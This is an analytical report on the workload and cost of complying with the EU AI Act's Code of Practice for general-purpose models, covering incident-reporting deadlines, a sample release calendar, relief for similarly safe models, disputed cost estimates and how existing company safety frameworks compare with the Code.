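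The Code describes one arrangement that normally satisfies the first part of this commitment. A board committee oversees the process, while the executives in charge of research and products manage the risks. Another executive who isn't responsible for research or products, such as a chief risk officer, monitors their work. An internal audit function or its equivalent supports the person who checks the process. A company with a chief risk officer and an audit team may only need to extend their roles, but one without them may have to hire people or reorganise.

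For more than a year, companies had to interpret these roles without detailed guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for assigning them, but it only came out on 28 October 2026.

### Monitoring, incident reports and records

After release, the company must under Commitment 3 monitor how the model behaves in the company's own products and collect other information through methods such as user feedback, reporting forms and rewards for finding flaws. Separately from the outside testing before release, it must also give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company publishes its criteria for choosing evaluators, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

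Under Commitment 9, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

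These are calendar days, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to trigger the duty.

The first report covers the basic facts, such as what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and what the company is doing in response. A full analysis of the causes can come later. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

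A company needs people and systems ready for a serious incident, even if it goes years without one. A two-day deadline could easily fall on a weekend, and engineers can only reconstruct events if the company kept the relevant records beforehand. The Commission issued a standard reporting form matching this commitment in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It is less clear which incidents count, and Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that some future ones may fall outside the duty.

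Commitment 10 mainly covers record-keeping. For at least 10 years after release, the company must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its use in products, its evaluations and its safeguards. It must keep incident records for at least five years. It must also keep track of its main safety decisions, but it doesn't have to gather that information in one place until the AI Office asks for it. The company must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

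### A calendar for one release

The invented dates below show how the deadlines could fall for a company that is releasing its first upper-tier model and has no Framework yet. They leave out public holidays.

| Date | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The company settles its plan for a training run above 10^25 FLOP | It now has two weeks to notify the Commission |
| 11 January | It notifies the Commission | Within those two weeks |
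| 8 February | Its leadership approves the Framework | Within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 15 February | The AI Office receives the Framework | Within five business days of approval |
| 15 February to 12 March | The company runs a public call for outside evaluators | 20 business days is the Code's example |
| 26 April to 21 May | Internal and external teams test the nearly finished model | At least 20 business days is the Code's example |
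| 24 to 31 May | The company decides that the risks are acceptable and finishes its Model Report | Before release |
| 1 June | It releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of release |
| 22 June | Last day to send the full Model Report if the company sent an interim one first | Up to 15 business days after release |
| 1 December | It sends an updated Model Report | At least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions |
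| 1 June 2028 | It reviews its Framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if necessary |

The Framework is due by the earlier of two deadlines, which in this example is 8 February, four weeks after notification. The other deadline, two weeks before release, would come first only if the company released the model less than six weeks after notifying the Commission. For its next model, the company would already have a Framework and would only need to keep it current.

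An interim report lets the company postpone the full documentation, but the company must still finish its testing and decide whether the risks are acceptable before release. The interim report must contain the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and any major changes to the risk landscape. The company can use this option only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

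### Which steps can delay a release

Five tasks can hold up a release if they are not finished in time:

- approving the Framework, if the company does not have a current one
- completing the full risk assessment, including the company's own tests
- finding outside evaluators and giving them time to work
- adding safeguards and reassessing the model if a risk is not acceptable
- finishing the Model Report, or at least the interim version

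Of the remaining work, notification, quick tests, security, the assignment of responsibilities and most record-keeping can run alongside development. Monitoring, incident reports and regular updates come after release. Weak security could still cause a delay if it made the risk of theft unacceptable.

A company may also have to delay changes to a model it has already released. For example, if new tools would substantially increase the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the company must complete a new risk assessment and update the Model Report before customers get the tools. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply.

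In the calendar above, five weeks pass between the start of testing and the release. The rules delay the release only to the extent that the company would otherwise have released the model sooner. If it would have spent three of those weeks on its own safety tests anyway, the rules add at most two weeks, and they add none if it needed all five weeks to finish the product.

### Whether the AI Office must approve a release

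No step in the chapter requires the AI Office's approval. The Framework and Model Report must be "confirmed", but the glossary defines this as having the approvals required under the applicable governance procedures, and the Framework sets out how the company confirms updates. The AI Office may receive the Model Report on release day, which would leave it no time to review the report before release.

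The European Commission's list of documents that providers should submit fits this reading. It includes notifications, requests to reconsider a model's status, incident reports, Frameworks and Model Reports, but no application for permission to release a model.

The AI Office can still act after a model is released. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the enforcement measures. A cautious company might therefore talk informally to the Office before a major release and wait for its reaction, which could delay the release even though no rule requires the company to wait. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office has supervised companies mainly through technical discussions,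 and expected these to intensify after August 2026.

### What reduces the work

The most important reduction in this work is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Siméon Campos gives the example of a developer that releases three versions of a model together, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has less safety work to do for them.

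The earlier model, called the safe reference model, must have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full process. The company must also know this model in detail. That is easy for its own models, but for another developer's model, the company would need the weights and everything else necessary for a full assessment.

The new model then has to pass three tests for each risk where the company wants to use the rule:

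1. The company does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference between the models that could materially increase the risk.

If the model passes, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If it passes for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The company also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model. It still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks, and explain in the Model Report why the model qualifies. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe enough, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

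The rule greatly reduces the work for smaller versions and minor upgrades, but not for a new flagship model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors, where it helps little. An outside search or a long round of testing would probably disrupt the schedule most for a flagship model.

A company can also save work in these ways:

- **Reusing assessments:** it does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still fit the model's risks.
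- **Joint reports:** one Model Report can cover several models if the safety work on one only makes sense with reference to the others. The company can also refer to information it has already sent the AI Office.
- **Fewer updates:** the six-monthly updates apply only to a company's most capable models. It can skip one if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed since the last report, or if a more capable model will be out within a month.

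A company that replaces its best model every four months may rarely reach the six-month deadline, but it still needs a Model Report for each replacement.

Small and medium-sized companies, and those just above that size, can write less detailed Model Reports if they lack the capacity for full ones. They can assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. But they must still address the four specified risks, meet the security objectives and report incidents by the deadlines.

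The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* was written with large developers in mind, on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow these rules, according to a statement by its drafters. If the Act's compute threshold stays where it is and smaller companies start to cross it, the relief for them may be too limited.

### How much work is enough

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure frontier models. The chapter specifies which tasks a company must do but is much less clear about how thoroughly it must do them.

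Many requirements depend on the terms "appropriate" and "state of the art". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which can mean best practice or something more advanced. Best practice is whatever upper-tier providers accept as the best method at the time. "State of the art" is a higher standard, at the forefront of research, governance and technology. Companies must meet at least this standard in their evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates.

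The Code's examples of model testing methods include question sets, having experts try to get dangerous instructions out of the model, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. It does not specify when a company needs to run an uplift study, which is the most demanding of the three. Suppose two companies test similar models for biological risk using the first two methods, and one also runs an uplift study. Both might comply this year, but if uplift studies then become standard, the company that did not run one may have to do so for its next model.

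There is a good case for open terms. They let a company match its effort to the risk, so a model with modest abilities needs less scrutiny and less detailed documentation. A company can use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out a systemic risk, and the Code also encourages cheaper methods that work equally well. A fixed list of tests from July 2025 would have gone out of date quickly, and companies might have spent time on evaluations that no longer measured anything useful.

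However, a company cannot easily budget for a standard that keeps changing. Copying its competitors may not be enough, because the state of the art is by definition ahead of accepted practice. The company may learn that its testing fell short only when the AI Office examines its Model Report, and since August 2026 the Office has been able to impose fines. The chapter acknowledges that more detail is needed and asks the AI Office for continuing guidance on how to comply.

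Critics also worry that companies could do too little. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers still partly use their own criteria to decide what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. If so, leaving these terms open may reduce the work, because a company can stop testing early and defend the decision by its own standards. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

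Guidance is arriving piece by piece. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that helps signatories apply the Code consistently. Its July 2026 meeting dealt partly with monitoring after release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Piecemeal guidance probably helps established developers most, since they can also learn from the AI Office's reaction to their earlier Model Reports. A company new to the upper tier has to rely largely on the Code and whatever its competitors have published to work out how much testing is enough.

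## Cost estimates made before the rules applied

Neither the Act nor the Code includes an estimate of what these duties cost. The two figures critics quote most often, €400,000 and 17% of development costs, come from a 2021 study of different rules. Only one detailed forecast for general-purpose models seems to exist, a short memo from December 2023.

### What the 2021 studies priced

When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, most of its duties applied to high-risk AI systems, such as software that decides who gets into a school. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the cost estimates made for it did not cover such models.

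The Commission had hired a team from two consultancies and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, to estimate the costs. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) covers five requirements: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The team used the Standard Cost Model, a common way for governments to estimate the cost of paperwork. For each requirement, they listed the activities, assigned each a number of minutes, and multiplied the total time by an hourly wage of €32. They did this for an imaginary "AI unit" that costs €170,000 to develop.

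The activities took 343 hours and cost €10,977. Extra staff added €12,800, security testing €5,000 and data purchases €500. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of €170,000. The staff time was about 4.5 person-months, a little over two for the listed activities and the rest for the extra staff.

The 17% applies to a developer that does not already do any of this work. Renda and colleagues also estimated how much of the work companies would do anyway and how much they would learn over time, which reduced the cost for 2025 to €18,629, or 11%. The reduction is rough because they assumed that no industry could avoid more than half the cost, and ranked industries by how much data they use.

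The European Commission started from the same figures in its own impact assessment but reached a much lower estimate. It left out the cost of robustness and accuracy, because any company has to make sure its product works, and the cost of human oversight, because that falls on the user. The other three requirements came to about €10,000, and the Commission assumed that companies would do about a third of that work anyway.

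| Estimate | What it counts | Cost per system | Share of €170,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, full cost | All five requirements, with no work done already | €29,277 | 17% |
| Renda and colleagues, adjusted | All five, minus work expected anyway by 2025 | €18,629 | 11% |
| European Commission | Three requirements, minus work expected anyway | €6,000–7,000 | "Roughly 4–5%" (3.5–4.1% by division) |

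The official estimates differ by a factor of four even though they use the same task times. Most of the gap arises because some count the gross burden and others count only the added burden. The rest comes from differences in who pays for oversight.

The €400,000 figure comes from a separate estimate of the cost of the quality management system that providers of high-risk systems need. This is a set of documented procedures for how a company designs, tests and monitors its products. Renda and colleagues interviewed Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, who described a company of 100 people launching one medical device. Setting up the system from scratch, having it audited and documenting the product would cost €193,000 to €330,050, and maintaining it would cost another €71,400 a year. The first-year total is €264,400 to €401,450. When the researchers showed Cobbaert's figures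 to a workshop, six of the 11 people who responded thought they were the most realistic.

The Commission left the cost of setting up a quality management system out of its own estimate because it assumed that companies whose products need outside certification already had one.

Some omissions make the study's figures too low. Renda and colleagues excluded outside legal advice and the cost of entering the market late, and most experts at one workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. But the main problem with applying the study to general-purpose models is that they assumed the law would regulate only products sold to end users, and that work further up the supply chain would come under the rules once it reached the market in someone's product. Chapter V instead regulates the developer at the top of the chain directly.

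### How €400,000 and 17% spread

Some early coverage left out the study's qualifications. DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, reported in a headline that the study put compliance at 17% of "total AI investment costs".

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the percentage to estimate a total cost for the whole economy. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, its analyst Benjamin Mueller also warned that a small company with a high-risk product would face costs of up to €400,000, or about 40% of its profits. The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

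The €31 billion figure is 17% of €182 billion, the higher of two forecasts of AI investment in the EU for 2021 to 2025 in the study by Renda and colleagues. It assumes that every AI product is high-risk and that no company already has compliance measures in place.

Members of the study team replied in September 2021. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), they objected that:

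- the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they had assumed were 10% of the total
- even for those systems, it applied in full only to a company that met none of the requirements already
- the Act treated specific uses as high-risk, and not whole sectors such as education or finance, as Mueller had done
- a company would pay the full cost of a quality management system only if it did not have one, and would pay less for later products

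Their argument about the 17% figure is convincing. Assuming 10% coverage and allowing for existing work, they estimated an EU-wide cost of €347 million to €726 million in 2025, compared with Mueller's estimate of €10.9 billion.

CEPS suggested that Mueller had "probably simply added" the set-up and maintenance costs to reach €400,000, but the study also adds them and gives the total as €401,450. Mueller mistakenly applied that total to a smaller company. For a company with 50 employees, the study's range is €216,000 to €319,000.

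The Commission's staff also disagreed with Mueller about whether to count the quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), they said including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one. Mueller answered in Tech Monitor that leaving it out would favour established companies over new ones. Renda and colleagues' view that the set-up cost could keep small companies out of the market supports his argument. A realistic estimate would include the cost for a newcomer but not for an established medical device company.

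People kept citing the figures after these corrections, and some overstated them. A paper on the website of Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, gives the cost of a quality management system as "at least €400,000", although €400,000 was the top of the original range.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), an academic paper about ways to avoid the Act, extends cost estimates for high-risk systems to AI in general. It states that bringing some AI "systems and models" into compliance could cost as much as €400,000, and that the Act could add up to 17% to the development costs of "affected AI efforts". It cites the CEPS article for the 17%, although that article was written to stop people from using the number too broadly. Because the Act had rules for general-purpose models by 2025, a reader could easily assume that these figures were calculated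 for those models.

Other estimates from critics also concern high-risk products. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, puts the initial cost for a 50-person company at €320,000 to €600,000, with up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The bottom of that range is almost exactly the top of the study's range for a company of that size. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned more generally of "unjustified increases in compliance costs" in *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024). Its members have an interest in lighter rules, just as the Commission had an interest in showing that its proposal was affordable.

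Repeating the 17% and €400,000 figures makes the evidence for them look stronger than it is. The 17% comes from one list of tasks, and the €400,000 comes largely from one expert's experience with medical devices.

### Official estimates since 2021

The Commission does not appear to have publicised any estimate of what the duties for general-purpose models cost. The official savings estimates published since 2021 do not cover these duties.

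The most recent estimates accompanied the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, while companies were campaigning for relief. Eunews (2025) reported that the changes to the AI Act would save at least €225 million a year. The savings would come from giving companies slightly above the size limit for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) some of the concessions that SMEs already had, such as simpler technical documentation.

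This simpler documentation is for high-risk systems, so the €225 million does not measure the cost of the Model Documentation Form or the Model Report. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists several other simplifications, including more freedom in how companies monitor their products after release and less registration work. None of the changes it lists reduces the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

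Larger figures from the same announcement are even less relevant. According to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the measures could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but the package also covers data and cybersecurity law. Digital "business wallets" would save a further €150 billion a year, but only if every company adopts them, according to the Commission's *Digital Package*.

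The European Commission's legal proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), refers to a staff working document, SWD(2025) 836, which would be the natural place to look for a more detailed breakdown of costs and savings.

### The Future Society's estimate for general-purpose models

The one detailed forecast for general-purpose models came from The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, published in December 2023 just before the final round of negotiations, concluded that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model, and called this "negligible".

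The memo estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the Parliament's version of the Act, the strictest text under negotiation. The Future Society used public information and interviews with experts at AI companies and testing organisations. The estimate covered three items and counted only work that developers were not already doing.

For internal evaluations, the memo assumes five full-time staff for each model, on top of the company's existing testers. Three are operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers on €424,906, the highest salary The Future Society found in job advertisements for such work. They need three months for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a third longer each time training compute grows tenfold, which gives 5.3 months at 10^26.

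The Future Society assumed that outside experts would evaluate most models in ten days of work over one month, at $3,000 a day, and a 10^26 model in 30 days over three months. It added a flat €30,000 fee for the evaluator and the equivalent of one and a half of the developer's employees to help. It also allowed for the chance that a model would fail and need a second evaluation, which it put at 10% for a 10^24 model and 90% for a 10^26 model.

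The memo adds a flat €360,000 per model, made up of €30,000 for documentation and €330,000 for a quality management system. Both are again the medical device figures from 2021. The €330,000 already included up to €30,000 for documentation, so the memo seems to count that part twice. But it leaves out the €71,400 a year for maintenance.

The sums can be reproduced from these assumptions. The table also converts the staffing to person-months, which the memo does not do.

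| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25) | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €483,333 | €507,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €160,939 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| **Total** | **€0.82 million** | **€0.98 million** | **€1.03 million** | **€1.41 million** |
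| Investment in the model, before compliance | €61 million | €234 million | €457 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of the total | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.22% | 0.07% |
| Person-months, internal evaluation team | 15 | 20 | 21 | 27 |
| Person-months, staff helping outside evaluators | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 8.6 |

The developer's own staff would therefore spend about 17 to 35 person-months per model on evaluation. Documentation and quality management would take additional work, but there is no good way to convert their cost into person-months because about a third of the original €330,050 was for auditors.

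The 17% fits general-purpose models badly because paperwork does not grow in proportion to the cost of building a model. The investment in GPT-4 was 2,700 times the cost of the imaginary AI unit, and 17% of it would be €79 million, more than 75 times The Future Society's estimate.

### Where the estimate is probably too high or too low

The most important number in the memo, the team of five, is an assumption. The Future Society describes it as conservative and the testing times as consistent with practice, but does not show how it arrived at the team's size. The 15 to 27 person-months are therefore an informed guess about extra work, not a record of what companies have spent on evaluations.

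For models below 10^25 FLOP, the estimate is probably much too high. Article 28b would have required risk assessment and testing for every general-purpose model, while the final Act normally requires them only for models in the upper tier. Removing the two evaluation items lowers the cost for a 10^24 FLOP model from €824,000 to €360,000. The final Act also doesn't require providers of general-purpose models to set up an audited quality management system, and removing that item leaves only €30,000. The real cost would be higher because the memo doesn't include the copyright policy or the public summary of training content.

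Several other assumptions raise the cost estimate for all models. The memo uses San Francisco salaries, which it puts at two to three times the European level. This raises the cost in euros but not the staff time. The memo also counts the full cost of a quality management system for each model, although a company would set one up once and use it for all of them. It also assumes a pass-or-fail outside evaluation that a company must repeat after failing. The final rules have no such evaluation, though a bad result could still lead to more testing.

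For upper-tier models, however, the final rules require much that the memo leaves out. The memo includes no costs for security, incident reporting, outside lawyers, or the executives and board members who oversee risk. For testing, it counts staff and fees but not computing power, and it assigns no value to the time a finished model spends waiting.

Outside evaluation may also cost more than the memo assumes. The memo budgets for one evaluation of the whole model, whereas the Code normally calls for outside testing for each systemic risk. At the memo's rates, one three-month evaluation costs about €216,000, so separate evaluations for the four specified risks would cost about €864,000. For GPT-4, this would raise the total from €1.03 million to €1.73 million, which is still only 0.4% of the investment.

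The Future Society called Article 28b an "upper bound" on how burdensome the rules could be. That was reasonable in 2023, but the Code has since spelled out far more work for the most capable models.

Security and delay could change the result most. In an invented example, if a new model would earn €30 million a month and compliance work delayed it by two weeks, the company would lose or postpone about €14 million, ten times the memo's whole estimate for a 10^26 model. The memo cannot show how likely such a delay is.

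The Future Society wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models and used its estimate to argue for them, so it had a reason to want a low number. But several of its choices raise the estimate, and it published enough detail for others to check the arithmetic. It described the figures as preliminary and the calculations as "back-of-the-envelope".

Its conclusion holds up best for the largest models. At 10^26 FLOP, compliance would reach 1% of the investment only if it cost 14 times The Future Society's estimate. At 10^25 FLOP, about 2.4 times the estimate would be enough, and security work alone might account for that increase at a company that had little protection before.

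### Why a share of investment misleads for smaller providers

All the percentages in the memo depend on what The Future Society counts as investment. Most of the €457 million it counts for GPT-4 is the purchase price of 25,000 chips and supporting equipment. The Future Society argues that this is the right basis for comparison because leading developers often have to buy their own chips, and raising the money to do so is the main obstacle to building such a model.

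But a company can use the same chips to train its next model or to serve customers. Counting only a tenth of the hardware cost toward GPT-4 raises compliance's share of the investment from 0.2% to 1.2%. A company that rents its chips is in a similar position, because it pays only for the time it uses.

The staff costs in the memo also come from a large developer. The Future Society used half of OpenAI's 2022 staff spending, about €41 million, as the staff cost for every size of model. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, this is two thirds of the investment. A start-up or a university group could train a model of that size with a far smaller payroll, and the same compliance work would then be a much larger share of its spending.

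Suppose a company of 50 people rents chips to train a model just above 10^25 FLOP and spends €20 million on the whole project. The €20 million is invented, but a company that rents could plausibly spend much less than the memo's €234 million. The Future Society's compliance estimate of €0.98 million would be about 5% of the project's cost, compared with 0.4% in the memo.

Measuring the difference in staff time requires no assumptions about chip prices. The memo's 22 person-months of evaluation work for such a model equal about 0.1% of a year's work at a company of 2,000 people and 3.7% at a company of 50. The smaller company may also find it harder to spare the right people, because two of the five staff on the memo's team are specialist researchers it might need to finish the model.

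## How much of the required work developers already did

The Future Society tried to count only work that developers were not already doing, but it had to guess how much that was. Published documents allow a better estimate, because the leading developers were writing safety policies and reporting test results before the Code existed. One can compare those documents with the Code's Safety and Security chapter to find what they lack.

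According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, at least 12 companies had published or announced a safety framework by November 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it tests, monitors and controls its most capable models. Many companies also publish a system card for each major model, describing its tests and safeguards. The Code's Framework and Model Report resemble these two documents. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos calls Model Reports "basically system cards" that go to the AI Office. CSET takes nearly the opposite view, that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

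Both descriptions are fair, because companies already did most of the kinds of work the chapter covers, but few did all of it, and fewer did it as thoroughly as the Code requires.

### The Oxford mapping

The most direct comparison is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), which an AI governance group at the University of Oxford published on 11 July 2025, the day after the final Code came out. The researchers searched the public documents of over a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for passages relevant to the 16 safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

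So most of the draft had some precedent in the industry. But five companies out of more than a dozen is a minority, and some measures had fewer than five. The paper also says it does not assess whether any company complies. A statement that a company "may" consult outside experts can count as a relevant quotation, but it doesn't commit the company to having them test every new model. The final Code has ten commitments instead of 16, so the results don't apply to it line by line.

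Unlike later comparisons, the mapping uses company documents that predate the legal duties, which is an advantage because the practices in them were mostly voluntary. By late 2025 the duties applied, and a company might have adopted a practice because of the Act.

### Where the voluntary frameworks were thin

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a second study with the same lead author, gives a better idea of the gaps. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

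These percentages measure what companies have written down against criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so they don't show how much of the Code companies already met. They are still useful for identifying gaps. Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

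The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance (20% versus 75%), so a company that is behind there can mostly copy a competitor. In risk analysis, the best available practice scored only 39%, so a company would have to work out more for itself.

The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers with the Code in November 2025. Three of them, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had no public safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeated the exercise with evidence up to June 2026 and added Mistral, which had none either. The other five developers differed widely on governance:

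| | Who decides on release | Executive responsible for risk | Audit | Board oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside review of procedures, about once a year | Board and a separate trust receive the risk reports |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | None named; the safety group advises | Outside security audits | A board committee can reverse decisions |
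| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate governance function", not named | None named | None described | No board committee named |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Director of Alignment and Risk | None described | Board, with unspecified powers over releases |
| xAI | Not defined | None named, though each risk has an "owner" | None described | None described |

A company may have a function that its public framework doesn't mention. Large listed companies, for example, usually have internal auditors and may only need to have them cover a new subject. Mistral could also have sent the AI Office a Framework without publishing it, since the Code requires publication only in some cases.

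Meta's row changed the most. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute could not tell which leadership team made Meta's release decisions. In its April 2026 framework, Meta names the decision-makers and promises them "human, financial, and computational resources", which is almost the Code's wording. Meta has not signed the Code, but the resemblance suggests that the Act or the similar American laws prompted at least some of this work. Counting it as work Meta "already did" would therefore understate the added burden.

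### Two frameworks compared with the Code's list

Anthropic and Google are good test cases because both have detailed, recent frameworks. Anthropic has two, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which addresses legal requirements. The comparison below relies on summaries by the Future of Life Institute, except for Anthropic's testing schedule, which comes from an earlier set of indicators from the institute (2025).

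| The Code's Framework must cover | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| When to test during development | In its 2025 policy, full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning | Regular early-warning tests, and a new assessment when a version is meaningfully more capable |
| Risk tiers | Two for each of the four specified risks | Thresholds for CBRN, cyber, manipulation, and AI research and misalignment |
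| Safeguards at each tier | Yes, mostly in general terms | A recommended security level for each severe threshold, and a review of safeguards before release |
| When the company expects to reach the next tier | No forecast described | Warning thresholds, but no dates described |
| Whether outsiders influence release decisions | Not described | Not described |
| Who is responsible | Named roles | Duties assigned, but no named decision-maker |
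| How the framework changes | The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes updates | Review at least once a year |

Both companies had some material for most of the headings. The clearest gap is the forecast, which other companies also seem to have found difficult. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories met with the Commission and discussed how to make these forecasts, including by combining estimates from several companies.

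The differences between Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy are probably the closest thing to direct evidence of the added burden. The compliance framework has tiers for cyber offence and harmful manipulation, which the voluntary policy lacks. Under the voluntary policy, Anthropic may also justify a release partly by comparing its risks with those of competitors, whereas the compliance framework bases the decision on how likely and how large the remaining harm is.

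But Anthropic could reuse some of its earlier work. Its compliance document and its existing framework share thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the same tests can serve both. Anthropic also didn't have to write a separate compliance document, since a company can add the missing parts to its existing framework.

### System cards and the Model Report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, contains much of what the AI Office would want to know about biological and chemical risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic also tested the model on long virology tasks and on ordering DNA. The experts found the model good at drawing together published research but weak at tasks that needed a new approach.

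Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold, for help with known weapons, so it applied the safeguards for that threshold. It concluded that the model had not reached the higher threshold, for help with new weapons, partly because the model did worse than the more capable Claude Mythos Preview on two relevant tasks. This is close to evidence and a justified decision in the Code's sense.

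OpenAI followed a similar process for GPT-5 in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's safety group received two internal reports before the release, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. A company that already writes both reports has most of the information it needs for a Model Report.

Some required items are less likely to be ready, such as the full account of security measures and the six-month plans, which a company would normally leave out of a public document. The company has most of this material somewhere, so the extra work is collecting, checking and explaining it.

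The Code's reduced requirements for "similarly safe" models also have a voluntary precedent. Anthropic skipped its comprehensive assessment for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and relied on automated tests and comparisons instead, because the model was not "notably more capable" than earlier ones.

### Which duties are new

Five duties look like good candidates for work that almost nobody did before. They turn out to be new to different degrees.

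**Explicit risk estimates.** Several companies quantify the harm they want to prevent. Anthropic's compliance framework uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and OpenAI uses thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But companies usually don't state how likely such an event would have to be before they held a model back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Estimating likelihood is therefore new for nearly all developers. Meeting the minimum requirement may take little work, though, since a single word such as "moderate" can be enough.

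Testing models for harmful manipulation was probably new to nearly every developer when the Code came out, though some now do it. Anthropic and Google have thresholds for harmful manipulation, which the Future of Life Institute describes as exploratory. OpenAI does not list manipulation among the risks its framework tracks, and reviewers for the institute's index criticised Meta for leaving out manipulation evaluations. These tests also require research, since there is less agreement on how to test whether a model could sway an election than on how to test whether it can break into a server.

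The leading developers already give **written reasons why the risk is acceptable**. Anthropic does so in system cards and in risk reports every three to six months. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, once a model reaches a severe threshold. By contrast, xAI does not define how it makes release decisions, and it reserves the right to release a model if the expected benefits outweigh the risks.

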